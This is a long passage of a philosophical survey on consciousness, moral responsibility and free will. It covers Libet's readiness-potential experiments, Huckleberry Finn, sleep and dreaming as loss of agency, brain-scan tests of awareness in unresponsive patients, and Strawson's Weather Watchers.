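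Critics think that Levy asks for the wrong kind of awareness or for too much of it. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, changes the example of the thief so that an unconscious wish to impress his dead father drives him to take the bag. His belief that it belongs to a poor woman makes him hesitate, but he takes it anyway. He seems blameworthy because he went ahead despite that belief. Yet the belief did not guide his behaviour, so on Levy's definition he was not aware of it in the sense that responsibility requires. Hatcher proposes instead that people can be blameworthy only for a response to a reason they are conscious of, whether they act because of that reason or despite it. This keeps a role for consciousness and seems a clear improvement.

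Forgetting poses a more general problem for the view that responsibility requires consciousness. The philosopher George Sher imagines a mother who goes to collect her children from school on a hot day, gets caught up in a long dispute there and forgets that the dog is in the car. Many people would blame her, although she wasn't aware of the danger while the dog was suffering. Defenders of the view often trace the blame to an earlier moment when the person was aware of the risk. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, doubt that there is always such a moment. If you forget a friend's birthday because you never put it in your calendar, you may have forgotten to do that too. They conclude that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. They add that what people do spontaneously can reveal more about them than what they do deliberately.

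Levy's argument also depends on disputed science. Hatcher notes that Chandra Sripada has denied that flexible control depends on bringing together information from across the whole mind, and that Liad Mudrik and others argued in 2011 that consciousness is not the only way to do this. If either objection is right, a person could control an act even though the information guiding it was unconscious.

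### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* provides the best-known counterexample to the view that people are responsible for an act only if they know what is right or wrong about it. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he has absorbed his society's morality and believes that he is doing wrong and may go to hell for it. When he gets a chance to turn Jim in, he keeps helping him and can't explain why. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. On her reading, his time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to help against his conscious judgement.

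The consciousness thesis is consistent with much of this. It requires Huck to be aware of the facts that make his act good, and he can be aware that Jim is a friend who will lose his freedom without concluding that helping him is right. Robison points out in *Moral Worth and Consciousness* that Arpaly's own descriptions present Huck as aware of a good deal. Arpaly writes that an "awareness of Jim's humanity" makes him unable to turn Jim in. If so, Huck's case shows that people can be praiseworthy without having correct moral beliefs, but not that they can be praiseworthy without being aware of the facts that make their acts good.

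Arpaly also says, however, that Huck cannot bring this awareness to consciousness. Taken literally, that would create a real conflict with Levy, because information that Huck could not call to mind would not meet Levy's condition. Levy would then have to deny that Huck deserves credit, at least for responding to Jim's humanity. This seems harsh, but the example has become hard to judge, because it is hard to imagine a boy who talks with Jim every day and whose behaviour shows that he sees Jim as a person, but who cannot consciously think of him as one. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that the novel supports Arpaly's reading and draws from it a lesson about the importance of conscious moral deliberation.

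Robison goes further than Arpaly. No ordinary person has in mind all the facts that make Huck's act right, which would include that Jim is not about to harm anyone and never agreed to his treatment. Being aware of only some of them is not enough to earn credit either, since a boy who would help a friend do anything, however cruel, deserves none for happening to help with something good. In Robison's view, people earn credit when their values reliably lead them to notice and respond to the right things. This still requires some consciousness, because Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted in a trance, but perhaps only of a few sensory cues.

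### Libet's experiment

Levy's thesis concerns what people are aware of when they act. A different worry is that awareness comes too late, even when people are fully aware of acting. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues published an experiment that has shaped discussion of free will since.

Participants watched a spot of light on a screen go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Libet asked them to flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment in advance. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

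Libet was looking for the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that German researchers had discovered in the 1960s. It is too faint to see before a single movement, so he averaged the recordings from forty movements, lined up by the moment the muscle became active. When participants had not planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Participants said they became aware of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet also tested how accurately they could time a tap on the skin. They placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so he adjusted the estimate for the intention to about 150 milliseconds. Either way, the brain activity started at least a third of a second before the reported intention.

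Libet thought that free will might still exist as a power of veto, because a person had time to stop the movement after becoming aware of the intention to make it. To support this, he asked participants to prepare to move at a set time and then cancel the movement just before. The readiness potential built up as usual and then flattened out. But Alfred Mele has objected that these participants knew all along that they were not going to move, so it is doubtful that they ever intended to. It is also unclear why a decision to cancel should be free if unconscious brain activity produces it in the same way as a decision to move.

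Later researchers found signs of a coming choice even earlier. In 2008 a group in Berlin used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they were aware of choosing, but with only about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. From about 250 neurons they could predict a movement 700 milliseconds before the reported decision, with over 80 per cent accuracy.

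People who think such results rule out free will need an argument with several steps:

1. The readiness potential begins before people are aware of intending to move.
2. The start of the readiness potential is, or reflects, the brain's decision to move.
3. So the brain decides to move before the person consciously intends to.
4. An act is free only if a conscious intention initiates it.
5. So the movements in the experiment are not free.
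6. All our acts are like these movements in the relevant respect.
7. So none of our acts is free.

Libet's timing results have held up reasonably well. A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun and colleagues found a largely similar pattern, but also that few studies had measured both the brain activity and the reported intention, so the size of the gap between them is less certain than people often assume. Critics have mostly questioned the other assumptions: that the readiness potential reflects a decision, that free acts must begin with a conscious intention, and that flexing a finger is a good model of human action in general.

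### What the readiness potential may be

In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene published the most influential challenge to the idea that the readiness potential reflects a decision. Brain activity fluctuates all the time. They suggested that Libet's instructions give participants a weak general push towards moving, which brings this activity close to the threshold at which a movement starts, and that random fluctuations largely determine when it crosses that threshold.

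On the accumulation model, random fluctuations in brain activity would produce a readiness potential without any early decision. Similarly, if a river's level goes up and down at random and sometimes overflows its banks, the average level in the hours before each flood will rise smoothly. This doesn't show that the river was committed to flooding when the rise began, because on many other occasions it began to rise in the same way and then fell. Libet likewise looked only at stretches of time that ended in a movement. On the accumulation model, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses a threshold about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the intention to move.

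The researchers tested the idea by interrupting participants with clicks at unpredictable moments and asking them to move as fast as possible when they heard one. If the activity drifts up and down, the fastest responses should come when it happens to be high already. The recordings before the fastest responses showed a slow build-up that began before the click. Because participants could not have known that a click was coming, the build-up was not preparation for responding to it.

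If Schurger's account is right, one can no longer argue against free will by inferring an early unconscious decision from the readiness potential. But the account is a model that researchers have not agreed to adopt. In 2021, the year Schurger and others published a review defending this general approach, Eoin Travers and colleagues argued that the readiness potential reflects people's expectation, based on a plan, of when they will act. Nor does the model show that the conscious intention helps cause the movement. A random fluctuation that crosses a threshold is no more obviously the person's own doing than an unconscious decision would be.

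The assumption that a free act must begin with a conscious intention is weak for separate reasons. Caruso reports Levy's view that we should want our conscious weighing of reasons to affect what we do. Libet did not test this, because no moment for flexing a finger was better than another and participants had nothing to weigh. They had also consciously agreed to take part and follow the instructions, and this probably helped cause their fingers to move.

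Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues tested in 2019 whether results of this kind extend to choices that matter. Participants repeatedly chose between two charities by pressing a key. In some rounds the charity they chose could receive a real donation of $1,000, while in others both charities would get the same amount whichever key they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent before the ones that mattered. This casts serious doubt on generalising from finger movements to decisions about jobs or crimes. The important choices may still have had unconscious causes that a readiness potential does not reveal, so the result is not evidence that they began consciously.

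### Influences people do not notice

Those other causes may be a bigger threat to freedom than the readiness potential. Mudrik, Gur Arie and other scientists and philosophers reviewed them in 2022 in *Free will without consciousness?*. They ask the reader to imagine changing their mind in a polling booth, then learning that part of the reason was the shape of the candidates' faces or the order of names on the ballot. The decision felt free, but now seems less so.

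They sort the experiments into four kinds. In the first, researchers change how a choice is presented, for example by making one option the default, which affects whether people become organ donors. In the second, they change details that ought to be irrelevant, such as a defendant's race. The third kind concerns the state of the person deciding. Surgeons, for instance, become less likely to schedule an operation towards the end of the day. In the fourth, people are unaware of the influence itself, as when an image flashes too briefly for them to see. Across roughly 60 papers, the most common finding was that people knew about the relevant factor but not about its effect on them.

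Much of this evidence is shaky. One study found that judges granted parole more often after a meal break, which suggested that hunger influenced them. But prisoners with lawyers tended to go first in each session, and this could explain the pattern. Two large studies, run by 23 and 36 laboratories with more than 5,000 participants in total, failed to replicate the finding that self-control runs out with use. Unseen images typically have small, brief effects, which are strongest on arbitrary choices. Mudrik and colleagues put these doubts aside and ask what would follow if the findings were sound.

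They answer that people would be less free on particular occasions, but that free will in general would survive. They understand free will as control and the ability to recognise and act on reasons, both of which come in degrees. A judge whose sentence partly reflects the defendant's race may still be responding to how dangerous the defendant is. To refute free will altogether, researchers would have to show that people can never respond to reasons or control what they do, and no experiment has come close to showing this.

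Experiments could show that a particular choice was unfree if an unseen image made people choose against their conscious preferences in a decision that mattered to them, and they could not resist its influence even after learning about it. They could also show this if shoppers kept picking the product in the middle of the shelf although they knew of this bias and had a reason to overcome it. When people can use knowledge of a bias to correct for it, research on unconscious influences makes them freer.

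It is sensible to call a sentence mostly free if the judge was 90 per cent guided by good reasons, but that does not settle whether the judge is responsible for the extra year that the defendant received because of race. Levy's thesis implies that a judge who was unaware of the bias is not directly responsible for that year, while King and Carruthers's remarks about spontaneous conduct suggest that the bias might reveal something about the judge that deserves blame.

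### Whether consciousness has to be a link in the chain

Most replies to Libet try to show that conscious intentions can still help cause actions. Even if the intention to flex a finger right now comes too late to cause the movement, a long-range intention, such as to spend next summer in Italy, might still influence what a person does. The philosopher Markus Schlosser has objected that long-range intentions could have unconscious precursors too, in which case the conscious person might only be watching a process already under way. Marc Slors has answered that some intentions could not exist without conscious thought, such as those formed in planning a flight, which requires bringing together timetables, appointments and preferences.

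Both sides are arguably wrong to focus on whether a conscious intention caused the movement. For one thing, a conscious intention can cause the very movement the person intended, and the movement can still be an accident. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his hold. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip slips. His conscious intention helped cause the slip, but letting go was not something he did. So finding a conscious intention among the causes is not enough to show that the person was in control.

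Control does not require forming an intention consciously either. Someone who has just changed jobs may think carefully about whether to cycle to the new office or take the train, but by the fifth morning she simply gets on her bicycle. If only consciously formed intentions made an act her own, she would have been in control on the first morning but not on the fifth, which is hard to believe. She would also be in control only when she was unsure what to do.

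An alternative draws on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. Someone cutting an onion, for example, can say straight away that she is making soup. On this approach, the consciousness that matters to free action is the agent's understanding of what she is doing as she does it, not an event that sets the act off. The better she understands how her actions fit into her larger aims, the more control she has over her life. Libet's participants knew they were flexing their fingers to take part in an experiment, and brain activity half a second earlier does not show that they were wrong. The freedom they exercised was trivial, because moving a moment later would have served their aims just as well.

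The approach also gives a natural verdict on Parks, who according to the medical evidence did not understand what he was doing at any point during the attack. Anscombe described this kind of knowledge as the cause of what it understands, but a critic can still raise the question that troubled Libet's readers, which is whether the same brain would have produced the same movement without any understanding.

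A further difficulty is that people can misunderstand their own reasons. The people who preferred a male police chief could immediately and sincerely explain their choice, but the reason they gave was not what had moved them. Huck does the right thing but cannot say why. If control depends on how well people understand their own reasons, Huck has less of it than someone who helps Jim on principle, and his admirers will want to know why that should count against him.

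## Falling asleep, dreaming and patients who cannot move

Consciousness might also depend on freedom. When people fall asleep, they lose control over their thoughts and movements at about the same time as they lose awareness of their surroundings, and they regain both when they wake. Some philosophers have concluded that agency is part of consciousness, so a being that could not act at all, even in thought, could not be conscious.

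Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* opens with a description of falling asleep and waking. The narrator dozes off over a book and believes that he is its subject, a church or a quartet. As he wakes, the subject separates from him, and he is free to think about it or not. Aloisi (2025), in *On the Threshold of Dreams*, reads the passage alongside the work of the French philosopher Maine de Biran and describes it as a movement between passively identifying with something and actively separating from it.

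If agency and consciousness fade together, that does not show that one is part of the other. A tired brain might stop supporting both at once even if they are separate, just as a power cut puts out two lamps that could each shine alone. So philosophers who think that consciousness needs agency in the way that colour needs extension have to explain why it does. Their view allows for experiences that people do not control, such as toothache.

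### Sleep as a loss of will

Maine de Biran (1766–1824) held that sleep is a suspension of the will. In his view, a waking person becomes aware of being a self by feeling the effort of the will against the resistance of the muscles. After long use the organs stop responding to the will, and the effort ceases. According to *Awake, Asleep, Sleepwalking*, an article on his thought, he believed that self-consciousness vanishes in sleep and returns on waking because the same will meets the same resistance. He explained sleepwalking as movement the body produces without the will, which is close to what the experts said about Kenneth Parks.

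Maine de Biran believed that dreams fill the whole of sleep and that people forget most of them. He thought the will plays no part in dreams, so it explains only the self-awareness of someone who is awake. If he was right about dreams, they are experiences without agency, which refutes the claim that all experience needs agency.

His reasons for excluding the will from dreams are weak, though. He argued that dreamers cannot be paying attention, because they accept absurdities such as a conversation with someone who has died. But a person can pay close attention to an absurd hallucination. He also thought habitual movements happen without the will, but someone who brushes her teeth without thinking about it is still doing something, unlike someone who blinks at a bright light.

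Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, described falling asleep as a "relaxation of the will". Someone who stops working to play a game swaps one interest for another, but someone falling asleep lets go of all her interests. She may think about a difficult sum to make herself drowsy, but she no longer cares about the answer. Things around her also attract her less, so a dish that would usually tempt her hardly does. Husserl thought that the will lets go completely only in dreamless sleep, and that dreamers therefore keep some agency. His claim is thus about experience itself, not just being awake.

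Husserl could describe drowsiness from his own experience, but nobody can observe dreamless sleep from the inside, so he had to infer what happens there from how drowsiness progresses. He also did not explain why experience should disappear when the will relaxes. By contrast, Thompson (2016), in *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being*, discusses a traditional Indian scheme that counts dreamless sleep as a state of consciousness, along with waking, dreaming and pure awareness. If there is some faint experience in dreamless sleep, experience can continue after the will has relaxed. This is hard to test, because a sleeper who felt nothing and a sleeper who forgot what she felt would give the same report in the morning.

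### Two arguments about being awake

The British philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *Consciousness and the World* (2000), and Matthew Soteriou, in *The Mind's Construction* (2013), defended the narrower claim that being awake consists partly in the capacity for mental action. O'Shaughnessy chose mental rather than bodily action because a completely paralysed person can still be awake. He uses "consciousness" to mean awareness of the world around us, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out.

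One of their arguments concerns the way experiences fit together, which philosophers call synthesis. It has two premises:

1. Being awake requires a certain kind of synthesis.
2. Mental action is what produces this synthesis.
3. So being awake requires the capacity for mental action.

This synthesis has two parts. First, someone who is awake places everything she perceives in a single world, so she expects the storm she sees from the kitchen to flood the cellar too. Imagined worlds need not connect in this way. For example, a fire that destroys a tree in *Jane Eyre* does not harm the trees in *Gone with the Wind*. Second, she keeps what she imagines apart from what is real. If she pictures a dog on the sofa, she knows that she is only picturing it.

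The first premise is plausible, because both abilities tend to fail in dreams. The second needs more support. O'Shaughnessy argued that an intentional activity joins past, present and future. Someone working out a sum, for example, has to keep the earlier steps in mind while aiming at the answer. But someone hearing a tune also connects each note with the ones before it and expects more to come, without having to do anything. O'Shaughnessy accepted that passive experiences also retain the past, so his argument does not show that mental action is needed.

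O'Shaughnessy's better argument concerns how one thought leads to another. In a dream, a monster may give way to a football match without the dreamer knowing why. When people are awake, they usually understand why they moved from one thought to the next. O'Shaughnessy thought that only a mind that directs its own thinking could have this understanding.

Soteriou supports the premise with an account of how we tell imagination from reality. A waking person who pictures a dog knows that she is imagining it because picturing it is something she does. In a dream, images and emotions merely occur, so the dreamer doesn't know that she is imagining and takes the dog to be real.

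The other main argument begins from self-consciousness:

1. Anyone who is awake is conscious of herself.
2. The self she is conscious of is an agent.
3. So being awake requires the capacity for mental action.

Soteriou supports the second premise with cases in which people set a belief aside. Suppose a juror believes that the defendant confessed, but the judge has told the jury to ignore the confession. She has to weigh the other evidence as if she did not know about the confession. This constraint works only because she recognises it as one she has imposed on herself. So as she reasons, she is aware of herself as the person who set the constraint and is now following it, and that person is an agent.

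This seems right about the juror, but it does not follow that people are aware of themselves as agents whenever they are awake. The thought of disregarding a belief might simply occur to someone. A person lying in a bath listening to the rain may be aware of herself only as someone who hears it. Thompson similarly argues that the self is a process that changes with the way we are aware. We experience ourselves as bodily agents when we are busy with a manual task, and this bodily self recedes when we are absorbed in thought.

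### Dreams and daydreams

Both arguments best fit absorbed dreams, in which the dreamer does not know she is dreaming. Eugen Fink, a student of Husserl's, thought that a dream is imagination in which the person has become completely absorbed. Another student, Theodor Conrad, spoke of levels. Someone at work who daydreams about a beach is aware of both the beach and sitting at her desk, but someone who dreams about it experiences herself only as being on the beach.

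Critics object that people can recover the distinction between dream and reality without doing anything. For example, a noise wakes you from a dream about a beach, and you realise at once that the beach wasn't real. This shows that waking up is not a mental action, but O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou can accept that. They claim that being awake involves a capacity for mental action, and the noise may have restored that capacity too.

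It is less clear whether absorbed dreamers have any agency. Suppose you dream that you decide to rob a bank. On the usual view of dreams, you really made that decision, though in a muddled state. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds instead that to dream is to imagine, so you only imagined making it. As evidence, he notes that people are not at all responsible for what they do in their dreams. Soteriou (2017), in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, is not persuaded by this, because someone drugged through no fault of her own may not be responsible for what she does in that state, although her decisions are real. But he thinks a version of Sosa's view could help explain what being awake is, by connecting it with the capacity to exercise agency over one's own mental life.

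If dreamt decisions are imaginary, that helps a theory that distinguishes waking from dreaming by agency, but it counts against Husserl's claim, because a dreamer who only imagines robbing a bank is still having an experience. A dream could contain many imaginary actions and no real ones, just as someone watching a film sees the hero make decisions without making any herself.

People sometimes report solving mathematical problems or puzzles in their dreams. This suggests that some dream thinking is real, since merely imagining that one has found a proof would not usually produce a proof that still works in the morning. But this evidence is not decisive either, because unconscious processes may produce the solution, which then appears in the dream as a forgotten name may come to mind while one is washing up.

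Lucid dreams provide better evidence of agency during sleep. In these dreams people know they are dreaming, and some can influence what happens next. Lucidity comes in degrees, on a scale from absorbed dreams to waking imagination. Although she is asleep, a lucid dreamer can tell imagination from reality, which was supposed to be a mark of being awake, and she may exercise agency too.

O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou claim that mental agency is necessary for being awake, not that it is sufficient, so lucid dreams and problems solved in dreams do not refute them. These cases do suggest that the difference between waking and sleep must include something besides mental agency. A counterexample to their claim would be a person who is awake but has no mental agency, and the obvious candidate is someone daydreaming.

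A daydream may go from an imaginary football match to tonight's dinner to a film star. O'Shaughnessy claimed that an intention lies behind each change of scene and that the daydreamer knows in advance what is coming. This is hard to believe, because daydreamers often have no more idea than dreamers what they will think of next. Soteriou makes the more modest claim that the daydreamer knows she has drifted away from reality and could step in to change or stop the daydream.

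But it is doubtful that a waking person can always direct her thoughts. Synthetic Zero's *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2017) quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who claims that people lack mental autonomy for two thirds of their conscious lives, a figure that includes time asleep. Mental autonomy, in his sense, includes the ability to end a train of thought at will. Someone lost in a daydream cannot decide to stop it until she notices that she is daydreaming, and noticing is usually not a deliberate act. Those who link being awake to thinking actively could reply that she still has the capacity, since a question from a colleague would be enough for her to start using it, whereas a sleeper would first have to wake up. This reply preserves the link but weakens it, because being awake would then involve being ready to think actively, and a person could spend hours awake without doing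 so.

### Experience as a possible reason for acting

A revised version of the two arguments, published in 2024, drops the restriction to being awake and returns to Husserl's broader claim that all experience requires agency. On this view, everything a person is conscious of is either a possible reason for her to exercise her agency or the exercise itself.

The argument begins with what it takes to act for a reason. If you hear a noise and close the window, the noise is your reason, which is possible only because you are conscious of it. If you pull your hand out of a fire before you feel the heat, the movement is a reflex, because the heat causes it but is not your reason for it. This is a minimal conception of a reason. If you shut out what you take to be traffic, and it is really a siren warning you to take shelter, the noise is still your reason for acting. A dog can look for a bone for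 a reason, although it cannot reason about whether to look.

The next step in the argument is that anything one is conscious of could be a reason to act. Seeing a laptop gives you a possible reason to use it, and seeing a fierce dog gives you one to run away. Your own anger can be a reason to control yourself, and noticing that you are walking too slowly to arrive on time is a reason to speed up. On the revised view, the synthesis that all experience requires is the link between reasons and the exercise of agency, rather than the synthesis O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou had described.

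The revised view also answers the objection about the person in the bath. On this view, people are not always aware of themselves as agents. Sometimes a person is aware of herself as someone to whom things matter, or who wants something without doing anything to get it. But this receptive side gives her reasons to act. Some patients with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, seem to have lost part of this receptive side. They still feel that their body is there, but it no longer matters to them in the normal way.

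This gives Husserl's account of falling asleep the explanation it lacked. He observed that the will relaxes and that a delicious dish loses its appeal, but he didn't say how these were connected. On the revised view, they are part of the same change, because the dish can't be a reason for a person to do anything once she can no longer exercise her agency.

The link is supposed to be constitutive in both directions, so that acting for a reason requires consciousness and consciousness requires the capacity to act for reasons. The argument for the first claim is fairly persuasive, at least on this understanding of what a reason is. The argument for the second is too quick, because even if everything one experiences is a possible reason for acting, it doesn't follow that there must be an agent who could act on it. Every apple is possible food, but apples could exist in a world where nothing eats.

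The claim depends on what "possible" means here. It might mean that the experience would give a person a reason if she were able to act. A being that could never act would meet this condition, so the claim would not show that consciousness requires agency. Or it might mean that the experience gives a reason for something the person is actually able to do. The claim would then be informative, but someone who thinks that a being could feel pain while unable to do anything about it, even in thought, would reject it. Examples such as the laptop and the fierce dog cannot show whether such a being is possible, because they all concern people who can act.

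Defenders of the stronger reading could reply that it requires very little agency. Someone who cannot run from the dog can still attend to it or try to stay calm, and these are mental actions. That covers most of the experiences of normal adults. It is harder to be sure about a newborn's hunger, or a dreamer's fear if she cannot direct her attention. Some experiences may also offer nothing to act on, such as the pure awareness that some meditators describe. The philosopher Hohwy, whose objection to the scanner tests comes up below, doubts that any consciousness is completely empty but thinks that such meditators are the best candidates.

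The revised view also risks conflating Block's phenomenal and access consciousness. Access consciousness involves the control of action by definition, so its link to agency is unsurprising. Block's pneumatic drill is a harder case for the view. If you experienced the drill's noise for some time before it became available to you, during that time it was not yet a reason for which you could have closed the window. Defenders could reply that it was still a possible reason, because you could have noticed it earlier. But this weakens the view further, since an experience would then only need to be something that could become available to an agent.

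A more speculative use of the view is to help panpsychists, who think that even very simple things have some rudimentary experience, explain how many tiny experiences could combine into a person's. The suggestion is that they combine when the processes that guide behaviour are joined to those that produce it, so that the guiding information becomes a reason and the behaviour becomes an action. When the processes remain separate, the result is a reflex. But the robot without feelings also uses information to guide its behaviour in a unified way. Unless such a robot is impossible, joining the processes is not enough to produce a person's experience, and panpsychists still need to explain what the rudimentary experiences add.

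### Patients who follow instructions in a scanner

Some patients with severe brain injuries cannot show whether they are conscious. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, explains how doctors classify them. Patients in a coma are neither awake nor aware. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly known as the vegetative state, open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no awareness of their surroundings. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some awareness and may, for example, follow an object with their eyes or sometimes do what someone asks. Locked-in patients can hardly move but seem to be fully conscious.

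In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. While scanning her brain, they told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to rest. In another task they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. When she heard the tennis instruction, activity increased in the supplementary motor area, which people use to imagine coordinated movements. The house instruction produced activity in areas including the parahippocampal gyrus, which is often active when people find their way around or imagine doing so. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

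Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words normally last a few seconds and occur in areas that process language. The patient's responses lasted the full 30 seconds, until she was told to rest, and occurred in areas involved in the imagery tasks. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being asked to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity. This result comes from one person with an uninjured brain, so the length and location of the patient's responses are better evidence.

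A 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, used the same tasks with a larger group of 23 patients in a vegetative state and 31 in a minimally conscious state. About one in ten of the patients could change their brain activity at will, and one used the tennis and house tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. Correct answers are much harder to explain as automatic reactions to words.

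The largest study so far is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Patients with cognitive motor dissociation cannot follow instructions with their bodies but do so in their brain activity. Six centres in several countries collected data on 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of this examination, researchers tested the patient with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, or both. The instructions included imagining playing tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand.

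Of the 241 patients who did not follow instructions at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) did so in at least one of the brain tests. The figure varies with the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis at the bedside | Patients | Followed instructions in a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, not following instructions | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Following instructions or speaking intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

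Among patients whom the bedside examination classed as unconscious, the figure was one in five. Hawkins gives it as up to one in four patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, but that 25 per cent includes minimally conscious patients, who show some awareness at the bedside.

This figure may be too high or too low for patients in general. The patients were not a random sample, and many had survived for months and had access to a specialist centre. The rate ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different tasks and methods of analysis. But the brain tests miss many people who can follow instructions. More than 60 per cent of the patients who responded at the bedside failed them, as did up to 30 per cent of healthy volunteers in earlier work at the centres. Patients who had both fMRI and EEG were much more likely to pass at least one, but the results of the two methods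 agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

Detecting these patients can help predict recovery. In a study by Jan Claassen and colleagues, patients with cognitive motor dissociation were over four times as likely as other unresponsive patients to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day a year later. The tests therefore pick up something about the injured brain that matters for recovery, but this does not by itself show that a patient was conscious at the time.

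### Signs of consciousness and requirements for it

Doctors treat following an instruction as a sign of consciousness because it is hard to do automatically. The patient has to understand the words, remember them, and keep imagining the scene until someone tells her to stop. Understanding the words may not be enough to show consciousness, since the brain can process speech without awareness. According to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, clinicians distinguish patients who follow instructions from patients whose brains respond to language but show no evidence of conscious processing.

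The revised view about possible reasons offers a philosophical explanation of this practice. Asking a patient to imagine playing tennis gives her a reason to do so, and she could act on that reason only if she were conscious of it. Closing her eyes in bright light, by contrast, may be only a reflex. On this view, imagining something on request is an action even if the body doesn't move, so the woman whom Owen's team scanned was conscious and her diagnosis was wrong.

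Hohwy (2009), in *The neural correlates of consciousness*, is persuaded by Owen's argument that the patient responded voluntarily, but objects that a test of voluntary control is not a test of whether there is anything it is like to be the patient. If researchers compare patients who pass the tennis test with patients who fail it to find what makes a brain conscious, they may find only what makes a brain capable of voluntary action, because some of the patients who fail may be conscious but unable to act.

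Hohwy also considers an argument that does not mention the will. The patient's brain activity looks the same as that of healthy volunteers who consciously imagine playing tennis, so she is probably imagining it consciously too. He grants that this has some force. But the comparison covered brain areas involved in the particular tasks, which are unlikely to be what makes a person conscious in general. Activity that accompanies conscious imagery in someone already conscious might not indicate conscious imagery in a patient who may not be conscious at all.

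Part of this objection can be answered by distinguishing the claim that agency is evidence of consciousness from the claim that consciousness requires agency. Smoke is evidence of fire, even though some fires burn without smoke. Doctors who infer that a patient is conscious because she follows instructions rely only on the claim about evidence, so they can accept Hohwy's point that there may be conscious patients who cannot act.

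The claim that consciousness requires agency lets us infer that a being without agency is not conscious. It does not support the doctors' inference from agency to consciousness, because it allows that a being could act without being conscious, as a thing can be extended without being coloured. The other half of the revised view, that acting for a reason requires consciousness, would justify their inference. Someone who finds that half convincing can trust the scanner tests without believing that every conscious being is an agent.

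The tests also do not show that consciousness requires agency. They detect consciousness through agency, so every patient they identify as conscious will be an agent. They would miss any patient who felt things but could do nothing, however common such patients were.

The patients who fail the test do not refute the requirement either. In a study by Jonathan Bardin and colleagues that Hawkins describes, a patient who showed no response in the scanner later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. She had been conscious, but trying to imagine something is an exercise of agency, so her case shows only that the test can miss both. A true counterexample would be someone who later remembered experiences from a time when she could not have tried to do anything. It is hard to see how she or her doctors could be sure that she had been unable to try.

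In 1994 an American medical task force declared that patients in a persistent vegetative state are "unaware and insensate". Hawkins argues that doctors should instead presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and strongly consider giving them pain relief, although it can make them less alert and so interfere with rehabilitation. Even if consciousness requires agency, so that a patient with no agency cannot be in pain, a failed test does not show that a patient has no agency. The argument that pain requires agency is also too uncertain to justify withholding pain relief.

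## The Weather Watchers: conscious beings that cannot act

Doctors cannot be sure that any patient feels things but is unable to act even in thought, so philosophers who ask whether such a being is possible have to imagine one. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live scattered over the surface of a planet, rooted to the ground, and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology to behave in any way. Strawson adds, in a passage quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way" and that nobody else could observe any effect of their mental lives.

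On a grey morning, a Weather Watcher might feel the damp, see the cloud thinning in the west, hope for sun by noon and be pleased when the sun comes out. None of this seems to require it to do anything.

Strawson's target was what he called neobehaviourism, the assumption that wanting something always involves a disposition to public behaviour, such as being ready to walk to the kitchen if one wants tea (Milligan 2007, *Whimsical Desires*). The Weather Watchers want sun but are not disposed to do anything, so if they are possible, the assumption is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Strawson's own theory ties desire to feeling instead, so a creature that wants sun is disposed to be pleased when the sun seems to be shining and displeased when it doesn't.

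Strawson's story is about desire, and what it implies about free will depends on what the creatures cannot do. As he describes them, they are incapable only of public behaviour, so they might still count rainy days in their heads. A creature that could not act even in thought would be much stranger. A creature could act in both body and thought and still lack free will.

### Creatures that can think but not move

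Consciousness seems to survive the loss of bodily action, as it does in locked-in patients, and a completely paralysed person can still choose what to think about. But the Weather Watchers never had any dispositions to act. Milligan points out that paralysed people keep theirs, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating.

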